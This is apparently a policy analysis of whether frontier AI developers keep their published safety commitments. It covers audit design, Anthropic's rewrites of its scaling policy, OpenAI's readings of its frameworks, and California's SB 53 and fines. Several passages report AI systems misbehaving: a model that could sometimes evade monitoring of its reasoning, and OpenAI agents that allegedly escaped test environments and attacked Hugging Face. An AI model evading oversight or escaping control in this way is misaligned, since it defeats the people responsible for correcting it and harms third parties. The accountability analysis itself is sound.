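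Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). The technicians measured the same factories and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be unlikely if the readings were honest. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the difference wasn't only due to which auditors took part.

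The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Those factories faced the greatest risk of penalties from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its toughest ones for extreme violations.

The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each one contributed, or that random assignment alone would keep AI auditors honest. The repeated measurements may have mattered just as much, and they are harder to copy in AI audits. A technician can measure smoke from the same chimney twice, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a developer gave its testers "sufficient" time. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish factories for what the auditors found.

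Even so, AI developers could adopt most of the system. They could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could use the money to assign reviewers. There may be only four or five qualified organisations, and the body would have to exclude any with a conflict of interest, but developers would no longer choose their own reviewers. A second team could then recheck a few controls, such as whether minutes exist or an alarm reaches the right person, because these checks have clear answers. The case for this will become stronger in 2028, when Illinois begins to require outside audits.

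### What outsiders can find for themselves

Watchdogs can check some commitments without anyone's permission. They can see whether a company published a system card on launch day, whether the card includes the promised tests, and whether a framework changed shortly before a release. They can also compare the dates in different documents.

*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used this last method. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. The company published one when it announced Mythos Preview, but it had given some "launch partners" access weeks earlier, and the post argues that the requirement should have applied from then.

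The argument depends on what "publicly deploy" means, which Anthropic's policy doesn't define. Anthropic could say that the early partners' access was a private trial. The post argues that the announced release was also limited, to about 40 additional organisations, and that no principled definition would count one group's access as public deployment but not the other's. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion concedes that the case isn't "perfectly airtight". The critics have a reasonable point, but the wording leaves Anthropic a plausible defence, and the company's own Responsible Scaling Officer has the job of interpreting that wording.

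Anthropic was open to this criticism partly because it had published a specific rule and enough dates to test it. If it had promised only to discuss risks "in a timely manner", nobody could have made the case. Watchdogs will therefore tend to find more possible breaches at companies that write precise commitments and disclose a lot, so comparing the number of accusations against each company can be misleading.

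Many of the more serious breaches would leave no public trace at all, at least at first.

| Possible breach | What the public might see | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes no system card | Its absence on launch day | Anyone |
| Staff skip a promised test | Perhaps a gap in the system card | Testers, or a reviewer with their records |
| Security is weaker than promised | Nothing, unless a theft becomes public | Security staff, or a reviewer with technical access |
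| An executive ignores a required objection | Nothing, unless someone speaks out | The people involved, and perhaps the board |
| Staff use a new model internally before the promised checks | Nothing, if the company never mentions the model | Staff, or a reviewer with the access logs |

Small changes to a model can be just as hard to see. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" adjustments to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests and that the model card hadn't mentioned them. Nothing suggests that these adjustments were dangerous or broke a commitment, but a reader of the card would have assumed that Google had tested exactly the model it released. A company could hide a larger change in the same way.

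Outsiders may not even know that a model exists. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August report, discusses an unreleased system that the company calls Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's policy requires Risk Reports to cover internal models that could pose significant new risks. If a developer without such a rule started using a similar model before finishing its safety checks, a watchdog wouldn't know to ask about it.

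## What is a commitment worth if the developer can rewrite it?

A developer can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. Companies can nearly always amend their own safety frameworks, and Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some edits made the policy stricter, and many changed little, but the February 2026 rewrite removed the pause commitment, which many people had considered the most important part.

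### How the pause commitment changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build models faster than it could prepare the required safeguards (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). An escape clause let Anthropic relax this commitment, but only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's example, in which "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that a global catastrophe is imminent unless someone stops it, and AI would help to stop it.

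In October 2024 Anthropic made the clause much wider. It now covered any other developer, bad actor or not, that passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

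Suppose a well-meaning competitor with worse security than Anthropic's was a month away from a model that could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic would have had to keep its own safeguards under the 2023 wording, but could have argued for lowering them under the 2024 wording. Yet the new clause was in a footnote, and the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

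| Version | Promise to hold models back | When Anthropic could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause or delay whenever the required safeguards are not ready | In an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | Train and deploy no dangerous model without adequate safeguards | If another developer was passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards |
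| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | In any other situation |
| 3.1 to 3.4, from April 2026 | The same, and "strongly consider pausing" in other situations | In any other situation |

### What version 3.0 kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the ASL-3 safeguards, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous reporting channel and the yearly outside review. It turned the more ambitious safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It also added the Risk Reports and the roadmap.

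Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies if it has, or will imminently have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once Anthropic believes it has lost its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches their precautions. It will also make a significant effort to adopt any better safeguard a competitor uses, if it costs no more to implement, but won't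 necessarily delay a model to do so.

Anthropic's promises to delay leave a large gap, because neither applies if one careless rival is close behind. In that case, Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead and its competitors aren't all careful. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic already has rivals like this. Anthropic calls these commitments "necessarily high-level and limited".

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, it could hardly have had clear evidence that no other company would meet the threshold soon. The policy therefore probably didn't require the pause that Anthropic announced later that month. The pause applied to the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco,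 2026). Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced any comparable pause in the 29 months when it had a pause commitment.

This complicates both sides' arguments about the rewrite. It suggests that Anthropic was still willing to wait after dropping the commitment. But the company chose the timing itself, and a pause commitment is meant to limit that discretion.

### Edits before and after the rewrite

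In 2023, Anthropic also promised to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. According to its March 2025 change log, it had decided not to keep this promise. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels, so it made more sense to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That is a reasonable argument, but in May, less than two months after dropping the promise, the company activated ASL-3, at which point the promise would probably have required it to have tests for ASL-4.

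Before version 3.0, Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement.

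The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had already published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. The episode also gives some support to Karnofsky's complaint that rigid thresholds distort judgement, since so much depended on a call that staff could no longer make with confidence.

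Anthropic then rewrote the remaining threshold for AI research twice. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) instead compared the rate of progress with what it would have been without significant help from AI. In July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added a requirement that progress be twice the fastest sustained rate the company had seen before AI contributed much.

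Suppose AI capabilities improved by at most 10 points a year before AI helped with the research. This year they would have improved by 5 points without AI's help, but they improve by 10 with it. Under the April wording, that could count as a doubling, because 10 is twice 5. Under the July wording, progress would have to reach 20 points, twice the earlier maximum.

Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress doesn't suggest. The change made the threshold harder to meet, but Anthropic announced four months later that it had met it, so it clearly didn't use the new definition to avoid saying so. By then the announcement no longer required Anthropic to stop work, which made it much easier to be frank.

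### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. They meant that Anthropic had restricted its own future choices, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to his ship's mast to avoid steering towards the Sirens. Some also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

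Those conversations were private, but Mowshowitz reproduces a public one. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Hubinger now says he was describing the text, not promising that it would stay the same. That is a fair account, since the complaint was about clarity, but few readers would have guessed from his reply that Anthropic might later delete the passage.

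Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks the new policy is a substantial improvement, but he concedes that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments seem far more "ironclad" than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. He also accepts that the policy helped recruit people who were worried about AI, though he thinks Anthropic's stated reluctance to push the frontier of AI capabilities mattered more. Thomas has no obvious reason to exaggerate these points, so the critics are probably right about the impression staff gave.

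Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted these policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. His record supports him. He helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and METR's first article on it suggested that companies leave themselves room to continue rather than pause if incautious rivals were rushing ahead. A company that continued for this reason was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Even Habryka says Karnofsky has been consistent about this.

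But Karnofsky's intentions don't settle what Anthropic promised, because he joined the company only in January 2025. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) maintains that the policy always contained a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. This describes the 2024 clause well but not the 2023 clause, which did not cover a rival that was merely careless.

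Anthropic relied on its general power to amend the policy rather than on the escape clause. In the introduction to version 3.0, it describes the danger of pausing while others race ahead, then says that "this situation has not yet arisen". Amending the policy requires the board's approval, but there are no conditions about rivals. Even a strict escape clause offers little protection if the company can delete the whole commitment without meeting the clause's conditions.

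Anyone who read the policy could see that Anthropic could rewrite it. Karnofsky argues that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, as other projects of his have done. But in the 2023 text, Anthropic told readers to expect mostly incremental updates, such as an extra safety level or small changes to the tests. So people who took the pause commitment seriously were reading the policy much as Anthropic had invited them to.

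Karnofsky also disputes that Anthropic can revise its commitments at any time. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. That is evidence that the old commitment had some force, since a meaningless one would have been quicker to remove.

But outsiders did not know about that year of work. Anthropic issued version 2.2, with its "public commitment" still in place, three months after Karnofsky began pushing to replace the policy. The company had not yet decided anything, and Mowshowitz says the board approved the rewrite only shortly before Anthropic published it. Even so, anyone choosing an employer in the summer of 2025 because of the pause commitment would have wanted to know that it was in doubt.

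On balance, Anthropic did not violate its policy by amending it, but it did go back on something its own staff had encouraged people to rely on. It is unclear how many people changed their plans as a result. Either way, forecasters can learn from the episode that a company can drop a burdensome commitment before it ever has to act on it.

### Is it better to drop a promise openly?

Williams and Freund describe three choices Anthropic had: keep the commitment and pause when necessary, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and offer more transparency in exchange. They prefer the third, which Anthropic chose.

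Many of the critics agree with them on this point. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz thanked the company for announcing the change before it had a dangerous model waiting for release. But they still think a company that breaks its word should lose trust, even if it had good reasons, because otherwise promises would constrain nobody. Mowshowitz now wants Anthropic to write that it is "intending" to do things instead of "committed" to them.

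Anthropic had a fourth choice, which was to publish the new policy as a fallback that would take effect only if it invoked the escape clause. Karnofsky considered this and doesn't think it would obviously have been a mistake, but he wanted the change sooner because he thought the old policy was already distorting the company's plans. A published fallback would have kept some pressure on Anthropic to prepare and forced it to say publicly when the emergency had arrived. But Anthropic would still have had an incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

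Williams and Freund worry most that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now copy its weaker commitments but not its Risk Reports. Karnofsky acknowledges part of the problem. He says a company could adopt the same policy and publish reports that reveal almost nothing, but he hopes companies will feel pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's reports as well as the text of its policy.

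Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The pause that began in November 2026 may require him to do so, depending on how long it lasts. The pause also fits his prediction that a developer is more likely to take a stand on a particular occasion than to keep an earlier promise to take one.

### How other frameworks treat careless rivals

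Three other companies had already added conditions about other developers' models to their published commitments by April 2025, ten months before Anthropic rewrote its own. The table uses their 2025 wording, and later versions may differ.

| Framework | What would let the company do less | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Nothing specified |
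| Meta, February 2025 | Its model would not "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Nothing specified, if the model is below the threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |

OpenAI's condition was the strictest. The company had to "rigorously confirm" that another developer had developed or released a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It also had to judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply earlier, when a competitor was about to cross a threshold.

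Even OpenAI's condition could let safeguards weaken gradually. If a rival's model already gives the public dangerous help, OpenAI can argue that a second such model adds little harm. OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival, but that is easy if the rival has almost no safeguards. A third company could then cite both to justify weakening its own safeguards. Each step might look harmless on its own, but every company would end up with weaker safeguards than it first promised.

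Google DeepMind's wording was much looser. It called some of its safeguards "recommendations for the industry collectively" and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not promise to investigate what others were doing or to announce if it was doing less. Anthropic took a similar approach in its list of industry-wide recommendations, published a year later, but was more open about which safeguards it would maintain on its own.

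Meta's condition is the easiest to miss because it is part of the threshold itself. Meta planned to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. If a competitor had already released a model that made the same attack possible, Meta's model would not be the only one to enable it, so it might never reach the threshold. Meta would not have to invoke an exception, and outsiders might not notice that the competitor's release had changed what Meta had to do.

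Comparing a model with what people can already use makes sense because withholding it protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is freely available. The comparison works less well when models differ in price, ease of use or reliability, as they usually do. A company that relies on such a comparison should have to publish it and name the other model. Anthropic's policy now requires something close to this. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to risks from other developers' models, its Risk Report must describe how competitors' abilities and safeguards compare with its own, and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation.

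### OpenAI's reading of its own rule

A developer can also keep the text of a commitment unchanged but interpret it narrowly. Critics say OpenAI did this when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Sam Altman had announced that the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework required special safeguards for models at that level. The safeguards were meant to guard against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. Because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, the watchdog argued that OpenAI had broken the law as well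 as its own commitment.

OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only when a model had High cyber abilities "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the model's system card.

This reading has some logic, because a model that can work alone for days has far more opportunity for sabotage than one that needs a person to direct every step. But OpenAI could have put the condition in the framework, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the existing text ambiguous.

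Even if OpenAI was right about the rule, it still had to show that the rule didn't cover the model. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes OpenAI's confidence harder to justify, though it doesn't prove GPT-5.3-Codex had the relevant ability, since a benchmark task may be much shorter than a campaign of sabotage.

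The timing is the more serious problem, because OpenAI clarified the rule in the same document that announced the results for the first model the clarification affected. In practice, OpenAI changed what its commitment required without having to amend it. Anyone who had read only the framework would have expected the safeguards, and nobody outside the company had a chance to object to the narrower reading before the release.

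### Making commitments harder to rewrite

Developers should be able to amend these policies, because they write them about dangers they don't yet understand well. Slowing down changes that weaken a policy and making every change easy to see would be better than a total ban on amendments.

Under Anthropic's rule for amendments, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This forces several people to consider a change, but Anthropic only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. A majority of the board could also drop a commitment over the Trust's objections, because the Trust has no veto. Anthropic already needs the Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers, and it could require the same approval for any change that weakens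 the policy.

A notice period would help too. A developer could promise to publish any weakening change 60 days before it takes effect, and to adopt stricter rules immediately. Staff, customers and regulators would have time to object while the old commitment still applied. Karnofsky wants amendments to involve somewhat less friction than the 2026 rewrite did, and he thinks people should judge them on their merits, without assuming that a looser rule is a worse one. Sixty days is much shorter than the year the rewrite took, and it would give people time to judge a change on its merits.

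Someone would have to decide which changes count as weakening, and a developer would be tempted to call most of them clarifications. Anthropic said it revised its AI research threshold in July 2026 in response to issues that had come up in discussion, but the revision also made the threshold harder to cross. An independent body such as the Trust could decide, or the notice period could apply to every change to a threshold or a required safeguard.

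Developers could also freeze the rules for each model once they begin its final tests. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, eight days before first applying it. Under a freeze, Anthropic would have had to save the narrower version for its next model or publish an exception for the current one. That would be inconvenient when a rule turns out to be badly designed, but the company would at least have to explain the exception openly.

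Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing what it has changed in its policy. Its policy page has marked-up comparisons for several of the smaller revisions, and the August 2026 Risk Report has a section on policy changes since the previous report. But as of its May update, the page had no marked-up comparison for version 3.0, and the change log covers that rewrite in two sentences and a link. The log lists five numbered changes for version 3.4, a much smaller revision. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but Anthropic could have listed each old commitment next to its replacement, or said that it had none.

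Anthropic keeps an archive of the roadmap goals it has completed or meaningfully changed, with their original wording and target dates. It has also promised to try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Anthropic could do both for the commitments in its policy, which matter more.

California's law requires large developers to publish and justify a material change to their frameworks within 30 days of making it. The public may therefore learn of a change only after it is made, and the requirement may not apply to a company that reinterprets its framework without changing the text. After its 2024 review, Anthropic said it intended to clarify ambiguities in its policy proactively. A firmer rule would require a developer to publish an interpretation before the first release that depends on it, and to follow the stricter reading until then. Under that rule, OpenAI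 would have had to add the safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex or publish its narrower reading before releasing the model.

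## Does a legal duty to follow a framework make compliance likelier?

A developer that breaks or reinterprets a voluntary promise has to answer to its critics, staff and customers. Since January 2026, a large developer may also have to answer to California's attorney general, because the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires each large developer to write its own safety framework and follow it. The law doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be.

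### How SB 53 turns a framework into a duty

Under the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, but the company decides what to promise on each. The subjects include its capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from models it uses internally.

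The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in GovAI's rubric. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have some duties, but the Act's fines apply only to large ones, so a well-funded start-up with few customers could train a frontier model without risking a fine.

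A large developer also must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company had good evidence that its safeguards were working and said so, this exception would protect the statement even if an engineer found a fault a month later. It would not excuse the fault itself if the fault violated the framework.

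Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the day they release it. A large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. SpaceXAI published its card for Grok 4.5 six days late. It may have broken the law as well as an old promise, unless it had published the same information elsewhere by launch day or the model fell outside the Act's definitions.

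Only the attorney general can sue for a fine under the Act. The fine can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as one violation. If a company skips the same promised test on three models, for example, a court might find one violation or three.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind the law. California trusts developers to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies some ways to check what they say. For example, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials may therefore learn about a model that no watchdog knows about.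 But these summaries are exempt from public records requests, and officials can't learn much from a summary if the assessment behind it was poor.

SB 53 is weaker on checking compliance. ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. According to a later Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

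### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Like California's, they centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

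Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. This answers part of ARI's objection, because an audit doesn't depend on someone leaking. How much the audits help will depend on who chooses the auditors, which made a great difference in Gujarat, and on whether the auditors test what staff do or only read the paperwork.

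The European Union has more power than any of the states. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

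The Commission fines companies for breaching the AI Act, not for breaking a promise as such. But a developer that signed the Code of Practice and then ignores it loses its easiest defence against a charge of breaching the Act. The Code also prescribes much of what a framework must contain, while SB 53 mostly lists the topics it must cover.

These powers are only months old, and the American laws may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, even as more states consider bills based on safety frameworks. Someone predicting a developer's conduct in 2029 shouldn't assume that California law will still require it to follow its framework.

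### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had already broken the law at least three times. According to Forlini, the group complained that OpenAI had promised in the framework to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, but had published no tiers for three releases: the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September.

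The categories are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control. It says the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had used to assess the models, does not cover that risk.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied and that it publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It cited the Preparedness Framework as its main policy.

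The framework's wording gives OpenAI some leeway. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it never explicitly promises to publish a tier for every model. It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and sets out none for harmful manipulation. California's definition of catastrophic risk also omits manipulation, so that part of the complaint looks weakest.

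On loss of control, though, OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing over the word "tier". SB 53's definition explicitly covers a model that evades its developer's control. If OpenAI assessed Astra for this risk under its framework, it had to publish a summary of the assessment and the result by launch day, whatever it called the result. If it didn't assess Astra for this risk, it would have to explain why, because the framework lists loss of control among the risks whose severity and probability OpenAI estimates.

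OpenAI's best answer is probably that it covered the subject without naming a tier. The law allows developers to include the required information in a system card, and OpenAI published its finding that Astra could sometimes evade the monitoring of its reasoning. The framework's Tier 2 describes a model that can "reliably" evade detection, including this kind of monitoring. Because OpenAI didn't publish Astra's tier, readers can't tell whether it thinks "sometimes" is enough for Tier 2.

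As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not seem to have taken any public action under SB 53, either on this complaint or on the watchdog's earlier one about GPT-5.3-Codex. The lack of action doesn't mean OpenAI complied, but it suggests that a well-publicised allegation about missing paperwork is not enough to bring a quick lawsuit.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. But the first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older, broader laws, not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, which are interferences with rights that a whole community shares.

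Much of the case is about broken assurances. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, when the environments were flawed and staff had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If a court accepts this argument, developers could be liable for safety claims made in a blog post or an interview as well as in a framework.

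According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI may have disclosed the serious incidents and left out trivial ones, so the difference doesn't prove that it misled anyone. Bonta says the company refused to give his office the details, which would make it hard for him to check.

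OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It also says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and that it will keep working with the attorney general's office (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

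Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, which may explain why the state turned to older laws. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reporting rule is separate from the duty to follow a framework, so the attack could have resulted from a breach of OpenAI's own rules even though the company didn't have to report it.

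In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the attack. The company had opposed the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The change of position may be sincere, but a stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so it would put OpenAI at less of a competitive disadvantage than a stricter promise of its own.

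The lawsuit shows that the attorney general will act within months when an AI company's failure has an obvious victim. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a developer quietly skipped a promised test and nobody noticed. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue deceptive business practices, but it too must first learn that a statement was misleading.

### When is a fine large enough?

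Suppose a developer could release a model today, but its framework requires two more weeks of tests. If it cared only about money, it would wait only if

*pF + L ≥ C*

where *C* is what the delay would cost, *F* is the fine for breaking the framework, *p* is the chance of having to pay it, and *L* is everything else the company can expect to lose, such as customers, staff and its reputation.

California's maximum fine for one violation is *F* = $1 million. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that there is a 50% chance that anyone outside the company learns of the breach, a 50% chance that the attorney general then sues, and an 80% chance that the court rules against the company. Multiplying these gives *p* = 20%, so the expected fine is $200,000.

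To estimate *C*, assume that waiting costs the company a tenth of its revenue for those two weeks. The table compares a developer with about $500 million in annual revenue, the lowest at which the fines apply, with one assumed to have $50 billion. The last column uses the EU's maximum fine and the same 20% chance.

| Annual revenue | Cost of waiting two weeks | Expected Californian fine | Expected EU fine |
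|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.9 million | $0.2 million | At least $3 million |
| $50 billion (assumed) | $192 million | $0.2 million | $300 million |

California's fine wouldn't be enough to make either company wait. Even if the smaller one were certain to pay the maximum, breaking the framework would cost it less than the delay. The larger one earns the $1 million maximum in about ten minutes. If it had a 20% chance of paying, the fines alone would make it wait only if it expected a court to count about 960 separate violations.

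On these assumptions, the EU's maximum fine is high enough to deter both companies, because it rises with revenue. But regulators may not impose the maximum, especially for a first offence. If the larger company expected to pay a tenth of the maximum, or $150 million, rushing would be cheaper even if the fine were certain.

A legal duty makes more difference when a promise is cheap to keep. Assigning a risk tier and adding it to a system card might cost $50,000 in staff time, which is less than California's expected fine of $200,000. SB 53 should therefore most improve compliance with commitments to publish documents, run inexpensive tests and keep records. It gives a developer very little financial reason to hold back a model that is ready to sell.

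The Unfair Competition Law could be more expensive, even though its penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. California is suing two OpenAI organisations. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each organisation, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million people who read a misleading statement, a single defendant could owe $2.5 billion. Californian courts have sometimes counted large numbers of violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

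California is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. That remedy suits a rushed release, because the company would lose what it gained by not waiting. SB 53's only remedy for breaking a framework is the fine.

*L* also includes many losses that the calculation doesn't separate out, and a legal duty can increase those too. A court's finding that a company broke its own safety rules would do more damage than a watchdog's accusation, and if the company is publicly traded, its shareholders might also sue. Lawyers who had little reason to read a voluntary policy have to check whether the company is following it once the law requires compliance. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company promises to assess the framework at least once a year. It also promises a plan to correct any failure to follow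 the EU's Code, but the framework makes no such promise for California.

Most executives don't calculate whether to break the law each time it becomes inconvenient. Many companies follow rules with small fines because their managers think they should, or because one exposed breach would make regulators suspicious of everything else. The formula is most useful for showing how much these other motives have to outweigh, which is nearly $192 million in the larger company's case.

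### Do these laws reward vague promises?

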